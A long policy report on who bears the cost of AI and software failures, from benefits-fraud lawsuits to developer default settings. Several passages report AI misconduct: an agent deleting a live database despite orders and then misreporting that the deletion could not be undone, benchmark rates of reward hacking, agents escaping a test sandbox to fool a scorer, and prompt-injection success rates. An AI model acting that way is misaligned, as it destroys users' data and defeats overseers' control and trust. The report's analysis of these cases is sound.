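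AI could widen the gap between organisations that install security fixes quickly and those that install them slowly. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a fix for a flaw, and a strong organisation installs it in five days while a weak one takes 90. If attackers need 60 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack, the strong organisation is never exposed and the weak one is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the strong organisation is exposed for four days and the weak one for 89. Both are worse off, and the difference between them grows from 30 days to 85.

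This advantage disappears when there is no fix to install. Attackers who discover a flaw before the manufacturer does can use it against everyone, and AI models that do original security research may find more such flaws. Water equipment already has this problem. A manufacturer may have to certify a fix, installing it may mean shutting the plant, and for some old controllers no fix exists, according to Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, whom McLaughlin interviewed. A rich utility can replace such a controller or put it behind a secure gateway, but until it does, it is as open to attack as a poor utility.

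Cheaper attacks also make smaller targets profitable. Suppose breaking into a town takes 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and brings in $1,000 on average, because most towns can't or won't pay a ransom. The attacker would lose $1,000. If AI cuts the work to two hours and costs $170 to run, the attack costs $370 and makes a profit of $630. Thousands of towns that were unprofitable to attack would become targets. Big cities would become cheaper to attack as well, but criminals already found them profitable, so the largest proportional rise in attacks might be on small towns. This is the best argument for expecting AI to concentrate attacks on weak organisations, but it is still a prediction, and it doesn't apply to a hostile state that wants to frighten people and cares little about profit.

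Strong organisations are also suffering serious attacks. McLaughlin reported that hackers with ties to Iran broke into Stryker, a large American medical technology company, in March 2026 and destroyed data. The Telegraph, as relayed by Axios, reported that Iran-backed hackers got into a British power plant around the time the attacks on US water systems began, and that the plant shut down for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. The country's wider power supply was unaffected.

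Defenders can use AI too. Tools that only list flaws are little help to a crew without time to fix them, but tools that act by themselves could be more useful to a utility with two staff than to a city with staff on duty overnight. Project Franklin's organisers are working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that defend water equipment in real time, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such an agent could also shut off a pump by mistake, so the crew would still need someone who can tell a false alarm from an attack and run the plant by hand.

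## Who has paid, and how the law divides liability

When hackers cut off a town's water supply, the town can rarely make them pay for the damage. But people harmed by a government's own system know whom to blame, and in Michigan and Australia many of them went to court. Both governments have agreed to compensate people they wrongly accused, almost entirely with public money.

### Michigan's $20 million

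Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings "null and void" and returned what it had taken. This left open whether the state owed him anything more.

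The agency argued that Bauserman had sued too late, and that he already had a remedy through the unemployment appeals process. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. Appealing a benefits decision was not enough, because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take their property without a fair hearing.

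Two of the dissenting justices argued that only the Legislature can create a right to damages. The third wanted to keep an older test, under which the plaintiffs would have lost. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who voted with the majority, added that the Legislature could limit the state's exposure by providing a good enough remedy itself, such as a refund or a better hearing. The ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights.

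The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, after a legal battle that Bridge Michigan said lasted nearly nine years. The Legislature had set the money aside, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so taxpayers paid for the settlement.

Most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement. Claimants had to sue within six months, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that this period began when the state first took their money. The ruling revived the case, which a lower court had dismissed. But it excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by then. Karl Williams, one of the three men who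 brought the case, lost his claim under this rule. The settlement also covered only findings that MiDAS first issued automatically, according to the Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

Of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, about a fifth (8,205) were eligible to file claims. Some of the others had never lost any money. Only 3,206 of those eligible filed. Lawyers received about $6.6 million, and about $13.2 million was left for claimants, or roughly $4,100 each.

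WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reported that the state had taken $5,159,693 from these 3,206 people, or about $1,600 each on average. Each received an award for that loss and another $1,139. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to people who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction.

The settlement came on top of the $20.8 million in refunds the agency announced in 2017. The agency's penalty fund covered part of those refunds, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Democratic legislators complained that the refunds didn't cover late fees and court costs that families had run up while the state held their money.

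### The contractors' $180,000

In March 2017, another group of claimants sued agency staff and three contractors in federal court under a civil rights statute that normally applies only to people exercising government power. FAST Enterprises, which adapted the software, and CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, argued that the statute did not cover them because they were private companies doing contract work.

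In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that claimants could sue two government contractors as if they were part of the government, because the firms' employees worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. Companies therefore can't count on a government contract to keep them out of such cases.

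No jury decided whether the contractors had caused the harm, and the evidence was disputed. One state official testified that FAST employees had helped to draft the forms sent to claimants, but two others testified that no contractor had. FAST also argued that the agency had been treating claimants' silence as fraud before the company arrived.

The court had also refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, which left four people with individual claims. In January 2024 they dropped the case in return for $180,000, or $45,000 each before any lawyers' fees if they split it equally, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded it was not responsible for the alleged harm.

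Paying all 40,000 people $45,000 each would have cost $1.8 billion, about 38 times the usual estimate of what Michigan paid for MiDAS. A class settlement would have been far smaller per person, but the comparison suggests that the refusal to certify a class saved the contractors a lot of money. The contractors paid $180,000, about 0.4% of the $41 million paid in refunds and settlements.

The officials did better still. The two supervisors who remained in the case paid nothing, because the 2023 appeal ruling gave them immunity.

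### Robodebt's two settlements

Australia has settled the same class action twice. Recipients sued the government in November 2019 for negligence and unjust enrichment. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, on top of refunds of the A$751 million the government had recovered. Only people from whom it had recovered money shared in that settlement.

The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them in September 2024 to seek an appeal against the 2021 deal. They wanted to add a claim of *misfeasance in public office*. This requires proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew of or ignored the likely harm.

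The claim concerned five senior officials, but the government would have paid as their employer. Justice Beach wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the case against the officials would not have been easy to prove, but that holding the government responsible for them would have been "smooth sailing". The government settled without admitting liability, according to the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

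The new deal, which the judge approved on 23 June 2026, is worth up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, A$13.5 million covers legal costs and up to A$60 million pays for assessing claims. Omni Bridgeway, a company that helped to finance the case, had a contract for 20% of the proceeds. The claimants' lawyers proposed giving it A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation, and the judge allowed A$35 million. That leaves about A$440 million for the people affected. The government gets back anything they don't claim.

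People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some other loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$20,000 for distress and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, close relatives can claim if a Robodebt contributed to a person's death and they became mentally ill as a result. People who received a letter get nothing if the department calculated their debt from pay details they supplied.

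About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2021 settlement had not required registration, and one objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register. The new settlement pays no compensation to people who don't answer a letter, even though Robodebt had turned unanswered letters into debts. The judge still considered the deal fair, and registration avoids spending money on tracing people who may not want to claim.

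This table compares the two cases. For the number of people Robodebt wrongly accused, it uses the judge's figure, which is lower than the royal commission's 526,000.

| | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly accused | About 40,000 | About 433,000 |
| Money refunded | $20.8 million | A$751 million |
| Compensation on top, before deductions | $20 million | A$587 million |
| Compensation per person wrongly accused | $500 | About A$1,360 |
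| People claiming from the latest settlement | 3,206 (8%) | About 125,000 (29%) |
| Average available to each, after costs | About $4,100 | About A$3,500 |
| Share of the latest settlement left for claimants | 66% | 80% |
| First lawsuit to last expected payment | 2015 to 2024 | 2019 to 2028 |

The last Robodebt payments will reach people about 13 years after the scheme began. Services Australia expects fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*.

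Michigan and Australia could both afford to pay, so neither was a *judgment-proof* defendant. A filing deadline, the refusal of a class action, or a registration form kept people from being compensated. Someone harmed by a poor town would face the same obstacles and might then find that the town couldn't pay.

### How contracts move the risk

A court decides who pays the affected person, but a contract between the developer and deployer can then shift the loss from one to the other. A *liability cap* limits what the developer owes the deployer, often to the fees the deployer paid over the previous year. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses.

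Suppose a town pays $40,000 a year for a system that decides who gets help with heating bills. The system fails, and the town has to pay residents $1 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the town can recover at most 4% of its loss from the developer. If the town has also agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the town's use of the system, the cost of any lawsuits residents bring against the developer will fall on the town, as far as it can pay.

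TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, found in 2025 that nearly nine in ten AI vendors capped their own liability. The figure doesn't separate large buyers from small ones, so it can't show whether towns get worse terms than states. Towns probably do in most cases, because a vendor has little reason to rewrite its standard contract for a customer paying $40,000, and the lawyer's time needed to argue over a clause could cost a noticeable share of that price.

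Small public buyers have some protection. Many US states bar public bodies from promising to indemnify a supplier, so a town doesn't have to negotiate the point. Towns can also buy through contracts a state has already negotiated, or use the model terms published by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that San José helped found. These options help most with ordinary purchases and much less when an update adds an AI feature to an existing product.

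Some small organisations sue their suppliers. The St. George Fire Protection District in Louisiana sued a Baton Rouge cybersecurity firm after finding hackers in its network, according to GovTech's *Louisiana Fire District Sues Cybersecurity Firm After Hack* (2026). In a case like this, a liability cap can determine whether suing is worth the cost.

Insurance might cover what the contract leaves with the town, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader one for AI of any kind. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so their existence doesn't show how many organisations have lost cover. An exclusion for generative AI would not have affected claims over MiDAS or Robodebt, which followed fixed rules, but it could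 affect a town whose chatbot gives residents bad advice. A large agency can set aside money for its own losses, while a small one depends more on insurance and may not have read its policy closely.

### What European law requires

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person.

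For benefits claimants, the directive's main weakness is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. A seized tax refund is a purely financial loss, so a rule like this would have given most of MiDAS's victims nothing. Some people whom Robodebt made ill might have had a claim, if they could show that defective software had caused their illness.

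Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European town in Braham's position couldn't use it to recover the cost of running its wells by hand. A resident who fell ill from contaminated water might be able to claim. Weak security can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a hacker also contributed to the harm. The maker of a pump controller therefore has a reason to stop shipping it with a standard password, whoever the customer is.

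The EU AI Act sets duties but doesn't give people a right to damages. High-risk systems include AI used to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system.

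A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially or uses another system for a new, high-risk purpose. A small county agency that adapts a general chatbot to decide benefit claims may therefore become a provider without realising it, and take on duties that even a large company would find demanding.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Under the original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. Each country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies.

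European data protection law may be more useful to someone in the position of MiDAS's victims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by computer, with or without AI, and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. If several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful processing, each owes the person the full amount, and one that pays it can then recover the others' shares. But a supplier that processes data on an agency's instructions is liable only if it breaks its own legal duties or ignores those instructions. A contractor like FAST could argue that it did what the agency asked.

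### Who can be sued in the United States

The federal civil rights statute used against MiDAS's contractors exposes towns to damages that state agencies don't face. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that a state is not a "person" the statute covers. A town is, and it must pay if its own policy caused the violation. If a town of 1,700 had adopted MiDAS's rules, its residents could have sued it for damages in federal court. Michigan's residents had to wait for their state's highest court to allow a damages claim against the state under its constitution.

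State AI laws add little for someone seeking compensation. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Since the same month, California has barred organisations that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant still has to show that the defendant owed a duty and broke it. Colorado's 2026 law on dividing fault in discrimination cases replaced a broader AI law from 2024.

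A lawsuit over hiring software may help decide when a vendor is responsible for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a business software firm, and none hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The following May she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

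The judge distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. MiDAS was much closer to the second kind, since it followed rules the agency wrote, so the agent theory would have been a weak basis for suing FAST. The theory fits modern AI better, particularly at a small employer that accepts whatever ranking the system produces.

Federal law against race discrimination in hiring generally covers employers with at least 15 employees, and those employers' agents. If a firm with 12 employees uses biased software, a rejected applicant has no claim against the firm under that law, and probably none against the vendor as the firm's agent. State law may allow a claim, depending on where the applicant lives.

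### Would the proposals have changed anything?

Strict liability for developers would have changed nothing in Australia, because the department's employees devised Robodebt and the government paid anyway. It could have made a large difference in Michigan, where refunds and compensation came to about $41 million, or 87% of MiDAS's $47 million price. A developer facing a bill that size would have had good reason to insist that an examiner approve every fraud finding, as CSG had advised.

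But FAST could have signed the contract in return for the state's promise to cover any damages. Since Michigan could pay, the promise would have put the cost back on taxpayers and removed most of FAST's reason to object. Developer liability would therefore have changed how Michigan's system worked only if such promises had been banned.

*Joint liability* lets an affected person collect the whole loss from any responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares. Some of the people whom Michigan's six-month deadline excluded might have collected from the contractors instead, but few would have tried. The average loss among those who received compensation was about $1,600, too little to pay for a federal lawsuit, and the court had refused to let claimants sue together. Robodebt had one defendant, so there was nobody to share liability with.

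Joint liability matters far more when the deployer is poor. Suppose a county's software wrongly takes $2,000 from each of 500 people, $1 million in all. A court finds the county 70% responsible and the developer 30%, but the county can raise only $200,000. If each is liable only for its own share, residents recover $500,000. Under joint liability, they recover the full $1 million, and the developer pays $800,000 of it. This is the same split as under Hay and Spier's residual rule, and the same objections apply.

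Either government could have been made to pay without compulsory insurance, but an insurer might have asked awkward questions. To renew a policy in 2018, it would have wanted to see legal advice on Robodebt, and the department had avoided getting a final opinion. If the law had required insurance to run the system, an insurer's refusal could have stopped it.

That depends on the government not exempting itself, and governments often exempt themselves. Insurers also don't usually cover losses that a customer knows are coming, so a policy might have paid nothing for the roughly four-fifths of Robodebt reviews that came after the warnings of early 2017, leaving the victims dependent on government money.

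A compensation fund could have helped the people whom the courts left out. The Dutch government took this approach after its childcare benefits scandal, offering at least €30,000 to each of around 40,000 recognised victims, or at least €1.2 billion in total. In Michigan, giving all 40,000 wrongly accused people the $1,139 supplement that claimants received would have cost about $46 million, more than twice the settlement, even without compensating individual losses. But nobody would have needed to prove when the state first took their money.

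A fund paid for out of general taxes gives no agency a reason to take care. Charging each deployer according to its record would give it one, but a small county makes few decisions to judge it by, and one unlucky year could make its contribution unaffordable. Charging developers according to how often their products fail across all their customers would be easier to do fairly.

*Exempting small deployers* would not have changed either case, because neither agency was small. It would matter for the county with $1 million in wrongful deductions. If the exemption protects the county from damages and the developer is liable only for its own 30%, residents can recover $300,000. If the developer is liable only for physical injury, they recover nothing, and an exemption meant to protect weak organisations leaves the whole loss with people who are probably weaker still.

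Colorado's original law had a narrower exemption. It excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from writing a risk policy and carrying out impact assessments, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. Such an exemption saves a small office work, and people can still sue under other laws. But it could make a lawsuit harder to win, because the skipped paperwork might have been the only record of how the office chose the system and what it knew about the errors.

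## How developers' default settings affect weaker deployers

Compensation comes after the harm, if at all, but a developer can act earlier through the settings it ships. A *safety default* is a protective setting that applies unless the deployer changes it. A benefits system might require an employee's approval before stopping anyone's payments, unless the agency turns that rule off.

Changing a setting takes someone who knows it exists, understands it and has permission to change it. Suppose a developer ships a product with a protection switched off, and 60% of large deployers but only 10% of small ones switch it on. If the developer ships the protection switched on and everyone leaves it on, coverage rises by 40 percentage points among large deployers and by 90 among small ones. Bad defaults also persist when nobody is able to change them. A rural hospital will probably keep the alarm threshold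 that came with its sepsis model, even if the developer chose it for city patients.

Capable organisations can opt out of a default, so it also costs less than a legal duty on every deployer, which was the most expensive arrangement in the earlier worked example. The best evidence on how organisations respond to defaults comes from ordinary software.

### Login protection at Microsoft

Multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so that a stolen password alone won't open an account. Microsoft at first left it to business customers to turn on. When Microsoft first offered it to all of them, under 2% of monthly users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst who covers the company. Usage had reached only about 9% by January 2020, even by the most optimistic measure, Weinert (2020) reported for Microsoft in *Introducing security defaults*.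 Weinert attributed this to small businesses wanting their email to work and not configuring security until someone hacks them.

In October 2019 Microsoft began switching the protection on for new customers. It soon covered more than 60,000 new organisations, and over 5,000 existing ones opted in. Only a few hundred, roughly 1%, opted out, mostly to use a more flexible version. The 9% is a share of users and the 1% is a share of organisations, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

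*Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that by May 2022 more than 30 million organisations had Microsoft's default security settings, and that they suffered 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole. This comparison was not an experiment, and many of the protected organisations were new, including some trial accounts with little worth stealing, which would make the settings look more effective than they were. But the comparison group included the protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller. A fairer test would compare organisations that joined just before the rollout began on 22 October 2019 with those that joined just after.

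Weinert also wrote that organisations without an IT team often have the most compromised accounts, but gave no rates by organisation size. The figures therefore support defaults in general, but the claim that weak organisations gain most is an inference from how few of them would have acted on their own.

Microsoft now switches on its security defaults for every new customer and has removed the 14-day grace period for registering for a second login check. According to Microsoft's documentation, the free version can only be turned on or off, and the adjustable version needs a paid licence. The free version also blocks old email protocols that can't handle a second check. If a town's only scanner uses one of them to send documents, the town must replace the scanner, buy the licence or turn off the protection for everyone. A large organisation would already have the licence and could make an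 exception for the scanner.

### Passwords and modems on industrial equipment

Equipment makers have been slower to change. The Iran-affiliated group that hacked the Aliquippa water system in 2023 exploited Unitronics controllers that shipped with the default password 1111. Federal agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. Unitronics then released software that makes users change the password, but it helps only where someone installs it.

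Britain has banned shared default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024, but the ban does not cover industrial controllers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings on most new products with digital parts from December 2027. Old controllers can stay in service for decades, so small utilities with little money for replacements will benefit last.

The July 2026 attackers reached some controllers through mobile modems. A commentator for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, pointed out that mobile network companies can give such modems private addresses, which are harder to reach from outside. If the companies did this by default for utilities, it would protect even a town that had forgotten it had a modem.

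### Apps that anyone could open

AI app builders such as Lovable and Replit let people without programming skills create software by describing what they want. An app that stores personal data needs rules for which users may read which rows of its database. Without them, a visitor can download a whole table by editing the browser's request.

In March 2025, two employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, checked 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 (10.3%), according to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). The exposed data included phone numbers and payment details. The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed some faulty apps. Lovable disputed that this was a flaw in its product, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own data, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in a vulnerability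 catalogue kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute. But customers who have never heard of access rules can't carry out that responsibility.

Part of the problem lay with Supabase, which supplied the databases. By default, every new table in the standard part of a Supabase database was reachable through the company's public interface. In January 2026, Supabase said it had switched on row-level access rules for tables that people create in its dashboard (Supabase, 2026). Tables created by outside tools, including AI builders, didn't get the rules automatically.

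Supabase then changed the default. Since 30 May 2026, it has been moving new projects to a setting that keeps tables closed until someone explicitly opens them, and existing projects are due to follow on 30 October. Supabase (2026) explained that the old default relied on a person reviewing each change, but AI agents now create many tables that nobody checks.

A wider search in 2026 by the Israeli security firm Red Access found similar exposure. It identified 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). WIRED, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that close to 2,000 of the 5,000 seemed to reveal private data. The share with a serious leak was therefore between about 0.5% and 1.3%.

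The exposed apps included one for a hospital, one for a school and one containing conversations from a children's care facility. But a Brazilian bank's financial information was also exposed, so a security department was not enough protection when employees built apps without telling it.

Researchers told Axios that some of the AI coding tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, directly attributes the leaks to the default settings. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change this with one click, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Comparing leaks from tools that make apps public by default with leaks from tools that make them private by default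 would show how much the default contributed.

Lovable protected its best-resourced customers first. Every project on its free plan was public, which exposed the source code and the user's conversation with the AI. Users had to pay for privacy. In May 2025 Lovable stopped enterprise customers from creating public projects, but it did not make new projects private by default for everyone else until November, according to its *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). Large customers may have asked first, but small ones went without the private default for six more months.

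### An agent that deleted live data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, even though he had told it to stop making changes. The agent wrongly reported that it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr reported that Replit announced changes within 72 hours. The company separated test databases from live ones and began work on better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

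Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. For most apps, Replit's agent can now access live data only through a read-only copy. Nobody has published how often agents deleted data before and after the change. But a read-only copy protects the data even if the model ignores an instruction like the one Lemkin had relied on.

Lemkin also had a public following and got the chief executive's attention within days. A county clerk with the same problem might have got only a reply from the help desk. The new default protects the clerk too, even if the clerk never complains.

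### The layers a developer controls

A default can apply to the AI model or to the software around it. This table sets out the main layers.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | How often the model cheats on a task | The model's developer; a customer can only choose another model |
| Permissions | Replit's agent reads live data but can't alter it | Replit |
| Spending and scale limits | A system pauses after a set number of decisions | The developer, or the deployer if the developer allows it |
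| Logs and alerts | Supabase emails project owners about tables without access rules | Supabase, though owners can ignore the emails |
| Human review | Lovable can stop an app with critical flaws from going live | The customer's administrators, who have to switch this on |
| Power to switch protections off | Microsoft reserves this for certain administrators | Whoever assigns those roles |

A limit on how many fraud findings MiDAS could make between human checks could have exposed its errors early. The system made 40,195 findings without staff in 22 months, or about 1,800 a month. If it had paused after every 500 until an examiner checked 20 at random, the first check would have come after little more than a week and turned up about 17 bad findings, since 85% of them later failed. At three hours per case, the checks would have taken about 220 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. They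 would have worked only if the examiner looked at the claimant's records, because Michigan's staff also made wrong findings when they followed the same rules as the computer.

Default logging matters most to organisations that keep few records of their own. If the software records each decision and the reason for it, an investigator can later reconstruct what a two-person office had no time to write down. Alerts are a less reliable safeguard because someone has to read them.

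Restricting who can switch off a protection does little in a small office. Microsoft automatically gives the first account in an organisation the highest administrator role, and in a town government that account may belong to whoever set up the email. Netlify, a web hosting company, lets large customers give some employees a role that can't make a project public, but its free plan allows only one user per project. For tiny organisations, a developer could instead delay such changes by a day or notify an outside body such as the state's IT office.

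### Do cheaper models behave worse?

Poor deployers would be worse off if the models they could afford were less trustworthy. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, or taking a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent whose job was to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

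| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

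Some results suggest that cheaper models cheat more. Flash, Google's cheaper line, came last. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all cheated more than the seven best models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But price may not be the cause. Age could also explain the difference, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is older than the Gemini 4 models, and Claude Opus 5 cheated over three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7, which is not open-weight, also cheated more than any of the four models that are. Settling the question would require comparing each model's cheating rate with its price per task.

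However much price matters, deployers can lower the risk by checking which model they are buying and keeping it up to date. But a town that gets AI inside a vendor's billing software may not know which model it is using, in which case the default that matters is the vendor's choice of model.

Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Faisal reported that Google's newest models were among the strongest against this, while attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. For a town whose AI system reads emails from strangers, this test probably matters more than the one for cheating.

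Results also vary between tests of the same behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports cheating rates as low as zero in a separate test of 13 models, whereas the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A low score is a reason to choose a model, but the model's work still needs checking.

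Even a top developer's other safeguards can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. A weak deployer needs several layers of protection because it is unlikely to notice when one of them fails.

### Who gets the best defensive tools

Models that are good at finding security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. In May 2026, security officials from more than a dozen US states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join their projects for testing new models' cyber capabilities, Axios reported. OpenAI had recently briefed some state and local officials on its cyber models. Anthropic briefed most of the states and released a test version of its security product, Claude Security, to all its customers.

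But many small organisations lack the staff to act on what such tools find, so some weren't rushing to get access. Chris Grove, of the security firm Nozomi Networks, warned that adding AI to poor security mostly creates more problems to solve.

Suppose a scan finds 200 flaws in a town's systems and a part-time technician can fix five a week. The work would take 40 weeks, and new flaws would appear in the meantime. If 30 of the 200 are in billing software that 500 other towns also use, the supplier can fix them once and send the update to every town. Giving the strongest models to software suppliers may therefore help small towns more than giving the models to the towns themselves, as long as the products install updates by default.

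Some flaws, such as an open modem, are specific to one town, and a state security team could look for them on the town's behalf. Axios reported that states that have spent years centralising their security are in a much stronger position. Elsewhere, a small town might have no one to ask. In May, Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, complained to the homeland security secretary that there was no effective plan to coordinate with state and local governments on AI threats.

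### The 2023 plan to move the burden

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for shifting responsibility for security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. It proposed a law that would hold software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but protect those that followed a recognised standard from lawsuits. This is close to the economists' argument for putting the costs of harm on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

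Congress did not pass such a law before President Biden left office in January 2025. In May 2024, CISA announced that 68 software companies had signed its voluntary pledge, whose goals included wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. Companies faced no penalty for breaking it.

The Trump administration then loosened the rules for companies that sell software to the government. An executive order in June 2025 dropped a plan to make these suppliers send CISA evidence that they develop software securely. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended a government-wide requirement that suppliers attest to secure practices, and let each agency decide whether to require this. Those rules covered only federal purchases, but they could have protected towns indirectly, because suppliers often sell the same product to all their customers.

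During the July 2026 water attacks, the official advice was mostly addressed to the utilities. SANS summarised it as disconnecting controllers from the internet, controlling all network access, securing modems, changing passwords, locking controllers in a mode that resists remote changes, practising manual operation, checking the controllers' files and planning to replace old devices. This is sound advice in an emergency, but a two-person public works department would struggle to follow all of it.

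New York requires water systems to meet security standards and pays for part of the work. The standards, introduced in March 2026, include compulsory security training for certified operators and, at larger drinking water systems, a named person in charge of security. In August the state gave 153 systems more than $9 million, an average of about $59,000 each, along with free technical help. This approach is quicker than waiting for manufacturers to change their products, but every utility has to do much the same work.

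### The case against strict defaults

Strict settings block legitimate work, as the town's scanner did. Supabase's new default can break an app because a new table won't work until someone grants access to it. The error message explains how to fix the problem, and Supabase also published instructions for undoing the change. A user who can't follow the error message may paste in whatever code restores the old setting.

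AI models that refuse dangerous requests could also put weaker deployers at a disadvantage. A utility operator who asks how an attacker might reach the plant's controllers looks much like an attacker. If the model refuses to help, a bank can hire a security firm, but the operator may have nobody else to ask.

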